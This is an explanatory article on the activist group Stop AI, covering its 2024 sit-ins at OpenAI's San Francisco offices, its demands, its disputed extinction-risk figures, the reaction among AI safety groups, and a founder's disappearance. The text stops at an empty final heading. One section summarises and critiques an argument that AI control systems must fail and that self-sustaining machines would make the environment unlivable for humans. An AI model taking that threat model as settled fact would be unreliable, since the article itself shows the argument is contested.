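# Stop AI's October 2024 blockade of OpenAI in San Francisco

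## What happened at OpenAI's offices in September and October 2024

Stop AI is an activist group from the East Bay, the Oakland side of San Francisco Bay. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans at most work, and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its members believe building either could lead to human extinction. They practise civil disobedience, which means they break the law openly and non-violently and accept arrest. Their main target has been OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, whose stated goal is to build AGI.

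Stop AI blocked the road outside an OpenAI building on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to an OpenAI office at 575 Florida Street, in San Francisco's Mission District, on 24 September. On 21 October members of the group blocked the Florida Street entrance again. They had announced this sit-in a week earlier, and said that they expected arrest and wanted a trial. The Florida Street office is separate from the headquarters that OpenAI opened in Mission Bay in March 2025.

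### The people behind Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were Stop AI's two main organisers from the start. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in December 2025 that Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved from Seattle to found the group in 2024. Reichstadter told KQED that he had left two teenage children in Miami to move to Oakland and join the fight against dangerous AI.

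Reichstadter was the more experienced protester. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he had worked as a jeweller for 20 years, held a degree in physics and mathematics, and had taken part in climate and abortion-rights activism. In June 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's overturning of Roe v. Wade. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the article, is a critic of Stop AI, and the group has sworn at her on social media. But her article is useful here because she kept copies of posts and recordings that others have since deleted.

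Remmelt Ellen, a third organiser who posts online as Remmelt, explained the October plan to outsiders in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. A July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) also lists Derek Allen as a co-founder, but his name does not come up in connection with the 2024 blockades.

Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". On 12 February 2024, No AGI demonstrated outside OpenAI with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development and keeps its protests legal. The protesters demanded that OpenAI halt AGI development and end its work with the Pentagon (PauseAI, 2024). Much later, PauseAI's US branch said that it had done most of the organising for the February protest, and that Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's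 leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Its statement appeared on the forum alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

The new group was small, and KQED described it as mostly people who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Techdirt quotes The Register, a technology site, as counting four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers around the Bay Area. That count may not apply to autumn 2024, when the group was only months old.

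### Two neighbourhoods, three addresses

The best source for the dates is an online notice from Stop AI, which gives a date and street address for each of the three acts over which Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to go on trial. In the notice, Stop AI invited supporters to a San Francisco courthouse for the trial on 6 January 2025, so prosecutors had brought charges within eleven weeks of the October sit-in. The table also includes the two protests on either side of these acts, since later accounts tend to mix them in.

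| Date | Place | What protesters did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI's "Mission campus" | Legal demonstration by No AGI and PauseAI US |
| 12 September 2024 | 1515 Third Street, Mission Bay | Blocked the road in front of the building |
| 24 September 2024 | 575 Florida Street, Mission District | Blocked the entrance |
| 21 October 2024 | 575 Florida Street, Mission District | Blocked the entrance again |
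| 22 February 2025 | 1455 Third Street, Mission Bay | Chained the front doors shut and sat in front of them |

The notice gives one side's account, but it was written close to the events and is very specific, and the group had little reason to invent charges against its own founders. Techdirt repeats the same three dates but mistakenly reports that the two men "went on trial" on 6 January. Stop AI had warned in the notice that the court would probably postpone the case, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported in 2026 that another member, Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

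The confusion between the two places is understandable, because the neighbourhoods have similar names and PauseAI US's phrase "Mission campus" would fit either one. KQED photographed the mayor at the opening of OpenAI's Mission Bay headquarters on 10 March 2025, and anyone who read about a blockade of "OpenAI's offices" after that date would naturally think of Third Street. Gazetteer SF also writes that Kaufmyn blocked the "gates" of the headquarters in February 2025, and Remmelt had said the group would block a gate on Florida Street.

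The court case added to the confusion because it combined defendants from different protests. When Stop AI advertised a press conference in November 2025, it wrote only that three members faced charges for "repeatedly blockading the doors of OpenAI" and gave no addresses. A few days after the hearing, Levy (2025) reported on the radio station KALW, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year", which would mean 2024.

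That date and the detail about the chains are both wrong. The San Francisco District Attorney says protesters put a chain and a large padlock on the front door, on the 1400 block of Third Street, on 22 February 2025. Stop AI had advertised a legal protest at 1455 Third Street for the same afternoon. KQED reports that Reichstadter ran the chain through the door handles, and that he and others then sat down in front. The chain held the doors shut, and nobody was attached to it. The sources for September and October 2024 don't mention a chain.

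### The sit-in of 21 October

On 14 October 2024, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Remmelt, 2024) reproduced Stop AI's press release with added comments by Remmelt. The group planned to "peacefully barricade, via sit-in" the entrance gate of OpenAI's office at noon on 21 October. The protesters expected police to arrest them. Once free, they would eventually return and block the gate again, until a judge held them in jail to await trial. Remmelt stressed that the group was non-violent and would refuse to work with any activist who had other plans.

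Remmelt also noted that OpenAI shared the building with other tenants. He thought the gates opened directly onto the public pavement, so the protesters would not be sitting on private property, but he was not certain and wrote that Kirchner could correct him.

Remmelt wrote that "we" would be arrested, but he named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as willing to be arrested repeatedly. Both men were promoting the action. Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI in one post, "These people want to see you dead." On the podcast *For Humanity* on 14 October, Kirchner said the group did not much care about criminal records, because a record would not matter if everyone would soon be dead.

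The sources contain much less detail about the day itself. The trial notice establishes that a blockade took place at the planned address on the planned date and connects Kirchner and Reichstadter with it. KQED provides some independent support, reporting that members were already facing charges over protests in 2024 when they returned to OpenAI in February 2025, and that the defendants readily admitted preventing business operations at the company.

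None of these accounts gives a headcount for 21 October or an arrest total. It is also unclear from them whether the sit-in began at noon, how long it lasted, whether any OpenAI employee was unable to enter the building, what the police did, and when they released anyone they had arrested. General web searches turn up no news report from the day, although the archives of the San Francisco Chronicle, the SF Standard, Mission Local and SFGATE may hold one.

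There were two defendants, but more people may have taken part, either by sitting at the gate without being charged or by standing nearby in support. Attendance at the group's later events does not show how many were there. The event site Luma listed 75 people for the legal protest of 22 February 2025 and five for the court date of 6 January, and the protests that Techdirt lists from Stop AI's Luma page are all from 2025.

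Remmelt was still replying to people under his post that week, but he did not mention the sit-in in his last comment, posted early on 22 October by the forum's clock. That comment ended a long exchange about unemployment and the incentives of AI companies.

Film of the action may exist. In December 2024 John Sherman, the host of *For Humanity*, released a feature-length documentary about people in San Francisco who were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Colbourn (2024), in *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, recommended it to forum readers as straight talking and "at times emotionally raw". According to Techdirt, Sherman made it with Stop AI, it had about 60,000 views, and it is no longer on YouTube or the podcast platforms. Sherman also deleted the October interview after Kirchner disappeared in November 2025. Weiss-Blatt has copies of both. It is unclear whether the documentary shows Florida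 Street on 21 October, but it is one of the more promising sources to check, along with the police reports and the court file.

OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the October blockade. About a year later, in November 2025, it locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Kirchner and gave WIRED no statement before publication. It also did not respond to KQED that December. WIRED obtained an internal message from the day of the lockdown, in which a member of OpenAI's communications team told staff that the man "has previously been on site at our San Francisco facilities". The message gave no dates or addresses, so it shows only that OpenAI knew of earlier visits.

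### Whether the October arrests were the first

The evidence suggests but does not prove that Stop AI's first arrests did not come from the October sit-in, although they are sometimes attributed to it.

The main clue about earlier arrests is an exchange under Remmelt's post. A commenter called Jason, who had worked as a law clerk in an appeals court, predicted that the police would probably respond with "catch and release", detaining the protesters briefly and letting them go without taking charges to trial. Remmelt replied on 15 October, six days before the sit-in, "'Catch and release' is what's happening right now." He added that he would be surprised if the authorities let this continue as the group kept repeating its barricades. If he meant the phrase literally, the police had already arrested and released Stop AI members by mid-October, most likely at the actions of 12 and 24 September.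 A slogan that Techdirt links to the 24 September blockade fits this reading, since it made light of getting a criminal record.

Speaking to KQED in late 2025, Reichstadter said the group blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February", but the trial notice lists a blocked entrance at Florida Street on 24 September. The notice is the better guide to when the blockades began, because the group wrote it for a specific court date within months of the events, while Reichstadter was summing up the campaign about a year later. His dates also allow for further blockades between late October and February, but no source gives a date for one.

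No source gives the date of an arrest, which weakens the case that the first arrests were in September. Gazetteer SF reports only that police have arrested several members since 2024. The charges over September do not prove that police made arrests then, because prosecutors can charge a person with a misdemeanour, a lesser crime, without an arrest at the scene. Remmelt may also have been imprecise, or repeating what his co-organisers had told him. September is still the more likely month for the first arrests, and booking records for 12 and 24 September would show whether that is right.

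## How the blockade was meant to stop AI development

Stop AI explained in its press release for the 21 October sit-in how blocking a gate was supposed to stop AI development. A colleague of Remmelt's wrote the release. In his comments on it, Remmelt disagreed with the colleague about how much a blockade could achieve, and he thought some of the colleague's claims about AI were wrong.

### The demands

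Stop AI wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company that is building AGI, and permanently ban AGI development. It made these demands in a notice for a 2025 protest, and KTVU's local television report *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* (February 2025) lists much the same demands. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes the goal as a binding international ban.

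In a longer proposal, written no earlier than late December 2024, Stop AI asked governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Governments would start with any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, and later lower the limit to 10¹². An ordinary laptop can do 10¹² calculations in seconds, so the lower limit would outlaw almost every useful neural network. Stop AI compared the lower limit to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed, while the limit is a total number of calculations. The group also wanted to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

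Only governments could meet most of these demands, and a sit-in at a company's gate puts pressure on a government indirectly at best.

### From the gate to the courtroom

The plan in the release had three steps:

1. Protesters would keep returning to the Florida Street gate after each arrest until a judge held them on remand, which means in jail until their trial.
2. At the trial they would plead the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.
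3. If they won, they might be able to block the entrances of AI offices and data centres as often as they liked.

Jail would have helped the group get its trial, but it would have ended the blockade unless others took over at the gate. Remmelt had named only Kirchner and Reichstadter as willing to go through repeated arrests. The last step also depended on one acquittal protecting later blockades, and a forum commenter with legal experience doubted that it would.

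In the release, Stop AI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Remmelt thought a small group could at most be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention to the recklessness of AI companies. He thought stopping AI development would then take many communities working together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies depend on, as well as the uses of their products.

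Remmelt's version is more plausible. Blocking a gate keeps people out of one building, but software staff can often work elsewhere, and the computers that train AI models are in data centres. Blocking a data centre might do more damage, but Remmelt expected protesters there would often be on private property, with security guards ready to act.

Despite his caution, Stop AI repeated the "very easily" sentence in its later proposal, next to a plan that needed far more people. The group hoped to draw 3.5% of the US population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. It took the threshold from political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments. To make the comparison fit, Stop AI called the US government tyrannical, then added that it meant the statistic only to show the power of peaceful protest.

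Stop AI's other model was Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances. According to the proposal, the group had the support of far less than 1% of the population when it pressured the UK into issuing no new oil and gas licences. But the Labour Party had promised this policy in its manifesto before it won the 2024 election, so it is hard to tell how much the roadblocks contributed.

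The group also thought public opinion was already on its side. It cited a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Remmelt gave the poll less weight, because clicking an answer takes little commitment and the wording of the question affects the result. He expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue, and saw the blockade partly as a way to reach them.

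Remmelt had also posted his commentary on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. A commenter there said he had written a lot about extinction but left readers to work out why disruptive protest would help. Remmelt agreed, but said he and Kirchner were too busy to write a proper account. He pointed instead to Just Stop Oil and to the Children's March, a 1963 civil rights protest in Birmingham, Alabama.

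Another commenter summarised the ideas of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, who argues that disruptive protest leaves the authorities with no good response. If they ignore the protesters, the movement keeps growing, and if they overreact, it wins sympathy and grows faster. On this theory, the tactic can work even if most people dislike it, as long as it attracts a committed minority. The commenter disagreed with parts of the theory, but the summary explains how a small blockade could lead to a ban more clearly than anything Stop AI had offered.

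### The argument for a 99% risk of extinction

Stop AI claimed in the release that AGI had a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction, because nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction. The conclusion does not follow, because if nobody can prove that a machine is safe, the risk is unknown and could be 1% or 99%. Remmelt called this inference "a reasoning leap" and offered a longer argument of his own.

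He agreed that proof is impossible, because nobody can test an AGI before one exists or model exactly how a self-modifying machine will affect the world over time. He thought this was already enough reason not to build AGI. He also argued that extinction was almost certain, because complex systems always eventually fail in unexpected ways. An AGI that had taken over our jobs and managed our environment would keep failing this way, and given enough time the failures would build up until they killed us. A control system could not prevent this, because it can correct only the effects it detects and predicts, and an AGI would have too many.

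His last step was that an AGI would evolve. Its code and hardware would vary, and the variants best at maintaining and copying themselves would become more common. Machines can run, and factories can make their parts, in conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. Remmelt therefore expected the machines to reshape the environment to suit themselves, whatever goals their designers had given them. He calls this "substrate-needs convergence" and developed the argument with the researcher Forrest Landry.

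Whether the risk of a fatal failure adds up to 99% depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. If it were 1% every year, the chance of at least one fatal failure would pass 99% after about 460 years. But if it started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% forever. So Remmelt needs to show that AGI could not keep getting better at catching its own errors.

A LessWrong commenter raised this problem with the example of semiconductor factories. They are highly automated and things go wrong in them, but people and machines notice and correct errors before they accumulate and kill everyone inside. Remmelt replied that factories also depend on people. They need a whole economy of human suppliers, and if a factory harmed too many of its workers, others would refuse to work there. Remmelt argued that an AGI that could maintain itself would not need people, so only its control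 system would be left to keep it safe.

This is a good answer to the factory example, but it does not show that the control system would fail. Remmelt relied for that on a list of theorems about the limits of control and on a model that Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, was still working on. The commenter thought that such theorems usually assume too much to settle the matter. One that came up was Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for predicting how every possible program will behave, though engineers can still check many particular programs.

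The commenter also doubted the argument from evolution, since people could design AI systems and institutions so that safe systems spread. Another commenter suggested dividing resources among many separate AIs, so that the rest could contain any one that went wrong. Remmelt answered that the boundaries between such AIs would blur and that one could hijack another, so their failures might not be independent. His argument gives reasons to worry about handing the economy to machines that don't need people, but it doesn't justify a figure of 99%.

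Remmelt's 99% was also a long-term figure. When a forum user, Vasco Grilo, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years below one in a million, Remmelt replied on 19 October, two days before the sit-in, that he agreed as far as AI was concerned. Five days before that reply, Kirchner had talked in his podcast interview as though everyone might soon be dead. The two organisers therefore had very different ideas of how soon AI might cause extinction, and Remmelt wanted the necessity defence to rest on harms he believed OpenAI was already causing.

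### What the expert surveys found

To support its warning, Stop AI wrote in the release that AI experts put the chance of AGI causing human extinction at 14–30%. Remmelt said his colleague took the 14% from the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and the 30% from a smaller survey. He distrusted the smaller survey because people already worried about AI may be more likely to answer it.

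A forum user called Oscar Sykes objected that the median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. Remmelt had described both 14% and 30% as medians, and admitted that he had made a mistake in checking. The 14% was a mean, so it did not belong in the same range as the 30%, which was a median.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents answered three versions of the extinction question. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers cover more than extinction.

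| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause this? | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Will future AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The release's 14% matches the mean for the 100-year question. Sykes was right about the median but traced the 14% to a different question, about how good or bad advanced AI would be overall. On that question, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean chance of 14% in the 2022 survey and 9% in 2023.

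The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A campaigner can reasonably quote either, since the mean reflects how worried that minority is. But readers who see "experts say 14%" will probably assume that a typical expert gave that answer, when the median was 5%.

In its press releases of April and July 2025, Stop AI replaced the range with a single figure of 19% and attributed it to all 2,778 researchers. This no longer mixed means and medians, but 19% matches the highest of the three means, and only 661 people answered that question. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the answer to this question should have been no higher than the answer to the first. It was higher, probably because the wording made people think of a specific danger.

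Grace and colleagues warn about such wording effects. They also note that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

Remmelt's colleague thought that researchers understate the risk because they don't want to believe their profession could end the world. Remmelt countered that they might overstate it, since their field has promoted the idea since 1956 that powerful AI is imminent. Later research does not settle this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, but learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

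Remmelt's concern about who answers surveys has better evidence behind it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%.

### When AGI would arrive

The release also said that some AI experts thought AGI could arrive "this year", meaning 2024. Remmelt wrote that this made no sense to him, because an AI system would need a lot of trial and error to learn to cope with the real world. But he added that anyone who did believe it should act.

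After the year ended without AGI, Stop AI moved the date, writing in its 2025 notice that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AGI would arrive in 2025. That overstated the evidence. According to the group's own proposal, Altman had answered "AGI" when an interviewer asked what he was excited about for 2025. Stop AI also defends early warnings in the proposal, arguing that little is lost if AGI takes longer than expected, but that it may be too late if AGI comes sooner and nobody has acted. This is a sensible reason to prepare early, but a group that keeps naming years will lose credibility when those years pass without AGI.

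Stop AI's proposal quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as giving AGI a 50% chance by 2028. His forecast is now for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed. Legg disagreed and kept his estimate at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thinking, three to six years after minimal AGI.

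So 2024 was too early, but perhaps only by a few years. Legg's forecast is harder to reconcile with Remmelt's view that the danger was much further away, although minimal AGI would still fall well short of the self-sustaining machines in Remmelt's argument.

### Objections to the message and the timing

Remmelt's post scored −13 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The most popular reply, at +121, came from a user called titotal, who thought the release was badly written and would hurt the cause. Because the 99% claim was in bold with a red highlight, titotal expected readers to notice nothing else. Readers could then look up what experts think, find that only a fringe minority believed the figure, and dismiss the group as cranks. In contrast, titotal argued, climate protesters could point to a wealth of scientific work. The reply also criticized the exclamation marks and capital letters, and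 suggested testing future texts on people who knew nothing about AI safety.

Remmelt replied that he broadly agreed and would use the advice. Another user, ClimateDoc, was less sure that the claim would do so much damage, arguing that climate science also gives little support to the idea of human extinction and that this had not stopped groups like Extinction Rebellion. Others disputed whether those groups claim that climate change will wipe out humanity. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that the public checks activists' claims against expert opinion.

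MaxRa, whose comment scored +26, admired the group's commitment but worried that the blockade came too soon and might be ridiculed, because the public and the media saw no immediate danger from AI. MaxRa thought a blockade would get better coverage after AI had done some concrete harm, and that the group could then turn the conversation to larger future risks. Remmelt conceded that there had been no single major accident. He proposed talking more about harms that he thought were already happening, such as job losses among creative workers, deepfakes, and the use of personal and copyrighted data to train models. These harms are more familiar than extinction, but none of them is the single shocking event that MaxRa had in mind.

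The argument on LessWrong was harsher. One commenter began with "Respect for doing this" but wished Stop AI would drop the 99% claim, because even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it. The commenter also called Remmelt's core arguments "crankery" and cited Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had read some of the work behind them and concluded that scientists would probably see it the same way.

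Remmelt answered that this was an appeal to authority, and challenged the commenter to say which premise or step was wrong. He cited Sandberg's involvement as a sign that the work was serious. He also denied ever claiming a mathematical proof, and said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" because the word "proof" had misled people. The commenter admitted that a quick look could not show that the work was worthless, but thought it was up to Landry and Remmelt to present it clearly. Understanding it fully meant reading Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics. The two then discussed the factory example, and Remmelt later noted that no one had answered his reply to it.

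A different LessWrong user called the survey figures "lies" and said the release sounded like a conspiracy theory. Remmelt corrected the numbers and agreed that the formatting and explanations should be better. He still defended the punchy lines, saying the release was a call to action for the general public.

By April 2025, Stop AI had dropped the 99% claim from its press releases. Under the headline "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", it argued instead that the companies building AGI must prove it safe, and quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who put humanity's chances of survival at about fifty-fifty.

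## Whom the blockades drew and whom they put off

Stop AI expected publicity from arrests to attract recruits. By 2026, it had received some publicity but was still small. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that year that the group had struggled to gain support in San Francisco, even though public anger about AI and data centres was growing.

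### Attendance after October 2024

The only attendance figures are for events after the October sit-in. They come from Stop AI's event pages on Luma and from reporters at Gazetteer SF, a local outlet, and Golden Gate Xpress, San Francisco State University's student newspaper.

| Date | Event | People | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | Court date for Kirchner and Reichstadter | 5 | Stop AI's event page |
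| 10 January 2025 | Legal protest at OpenAI, 1455 Third Street | 18 | Stop AI's event page |
| 22 February 2025 | Protest and blockade at the same address | 75 | Stop AI's event page |
| 22 February 2025 | The same protest | About 35 | Golden Gate Xpress |
| 2026, before Kaufmyn's trial | Press conference at City Hall | About 20 | Gazetteer SF |
| 2026, after her sentence | Press conference at City Hall | About 20 | Gazetteer SF |

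The event-page figures come from Luma, where people register beforehand and the page later shows how many "went". Some of those counted may have stayed at home, and others may have come without registering. A reporter's count covers only one moment and may include onlookers. For 22 February, the only event with both figures, the page total is more than twice the reporter's. At that ratio, the 18 listed for 10 January would mean eight or nine people attended, but one event is not enough to establish a ratio.

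The reporters' counts fell from about 35 to about 20, and a Saturday protest usually attracts more people than a press conference. It would therefore be wrong to say that attendance fell from 75 to 20.

The February protest was also about Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Stop AI billed the protest as "Justice For Suchir" and demanded an FBI investigation, and Balaji's mother came to make the family's case. A graphic designer in the crowd told Golden Gate Xpress that big tech was out to destroy people's way of life, while a part-time college instructor was worried about misuse of AI and loss of control. Some of the 35 people there probably came because of Balaji, not because they feared extinction.

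Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite everyone present to join the blockade. Only five people were at the entrance when the police moved in, including Reichstadter, the group's other co-founder. The invitation brought very few newcomers to the doors, if any.

The best-documented recruit is Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and became one of Stop AI's lead organisers. She has said she learned about the danger at "presentations", so talks seem to have drawn her in before she joined a blockade. Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined in 2025 and became the group's leader that October, but it is unclear what attracted him.

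The 20 or so people with Kaufmyn at the first City Hall press conference were Stop AI members, most of them dressed in red. Their number was close to The Register's count of the group's members and volunteers. The event seems to have drawn hardly anyone from outside the group.

### Press attention

In December 2025, Reichstadter said in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". Most of that attention came long after the blockades. The February 2025 blockade got local coverage, but the group did not make national headlines until November, first when a member of its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage, and then when Kirchner disappeared. Reichstadter credited the blockades with the subpoena, and without the resulting charges there would have been no trial for Altman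 to attend.

Stop AI, a very small group, also made headlines without blockades or arrests. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and acknowledge the risks of AI. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was starting to shut down.

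The attention did not last. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the first City Hall press conference and described most Stop AI events as poorly attended. Kaufmyn blamed short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. She thought many people were watching the livestream.

Reporters took more interest when Kaufmyn went to jail that August. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter was in jail awaiting trial in December 2025, so Kaufmyn was at most the first to serve a sentence.

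### Larger marches in 2026

Other protests against AI companies grew much bigger in 2026. In March, a campaign called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Futurism, its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called this the biggest AI safety protest in US history so far. Reichstadter took part. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Protesters held a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters.

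The turnout at these legal marches doesn't show that Stop AI would have drawn hundreds too if it had not asked people to risk arrest, because too much else had changed since 2024. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, described a surge of anti-AI feeling after mass layoffs, the spread of data centres, and attacks by unstable people who had been using chatbots. It also reported that young people were leaving their careers for think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups that oppose the AI boom.

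Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a 2026 protest at OpenAI's headquarters that had different organisers and a different cause from the blockade. People were protesting against a military contract, and they chanted "Quit your job!" at the company's employees. One woman there worked for a climate nonprofit and had been worried about how much water and electricity data centres use. A protest like this can attract people who have never thought about extinction.

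It is fairer to compare groups in the same period, and that comparison gives little reason to think that keeping a protest legal is enough to draw a crowd. In November 2025, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* described PauseAI's protests outside company offices as mostly small too. Stop AI promised that nobody would block a road or entrance at its 10 January 2025 event, but the event page lists only 18 people. The blockades may have put some people off, but before 2026 few people turned out for either legal protests or blockades.

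### The break with PauseAI

PauseAI's US branch disapproved of the blockades from the start. "I kicked them out," its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, said of Kirchner and Reichstadter, explaining that they wanted to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune). According to UnHerd, whose account is closer to Reichstadter's side, the two men met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which the organisation did not allow.

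In a 2024 press release, Kirchner argued that PauseAI might look radical to people who work in technology but "it is not radical amongst the general public". He thought the same was true of stopping AGI altogether. This answers a different objection from Elmore's. The public may well support a ban and still dislike people who block doors to get one, and polls about regulating AI do not measure opinion of blockades.

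PauseAI US described its rules in a statement after the threat to OpenAI in November 2025, when it had strong reason to stress its differences from Stop AI. Its volunteers sign an agreement to be non-violent and obey the law. Before a protest, organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site. They check every sign and reject some, such as those with pictures of blood that could suggest violence, and they ban exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as a threat. They also assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The wider PauseAI organisation counts damage to property as violence.

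Stop AI also offended people who shared its fears, often in ways unrelated to blockades. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. The protester called the speaker a murderer and then insulted the audience. The speaker chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. In April a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about extinction. The group also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known campaigner against building superintelligence. According to Techdirt, it called the head of the organisation behind LessWrong a "pro-extinction murderer".

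Emile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, was one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters and appeared on the first episode of its podcast. The group also kept the support of some researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who founded the campaign group Evitable, spoke at the first City Hall press conference and urged people to take direct, non-violent action. The San Francisco District Attorney, whose office prosecuted Kaufmyn, accused the protesters of endangering public safety.

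### Kirchner's disappearance

On Sunday 16 November 2025, Kirchner argued with other members about the wording of material for an upcoming demonstration. According to Hall, Kirchner came to him that evening to demand access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to a hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.

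Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next day but told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall is the only source for the remark, and reporters could not reach Kirchner. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and told the police it was worried about what he might do. It said he had accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done.

Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. Shortly before 4 a.m. the next day, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing, and members found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there.

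That afternoon, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside, to remove their badges when they left, and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", according to a San Francisco Standard report that Techdirt quotes. Stop AI warned the AI companies that he might be dangerous, but said it knew of no specific threat. A senior member of OpenAI's security team said there was no sign of "active threat activity". No source reports that Kirchner attacked anyone at an AI company.

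Hall spent at least two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for Kirchner, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Hall feared that Kirchner might hurt other people or himself. At the first City Hall press conference in 2026, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked Kirchner to get in touch.

Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. In July, *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, still called his disappearance mysterious. No later report says that anyone has found him.

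Stop AI restated its commitment to non-violence right after Kirchner vanished and again in April 2026, when it also said it had removed both him and Reichstadter in 2025. But Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn at City Hall in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

### Whether the rhetoric was to blame

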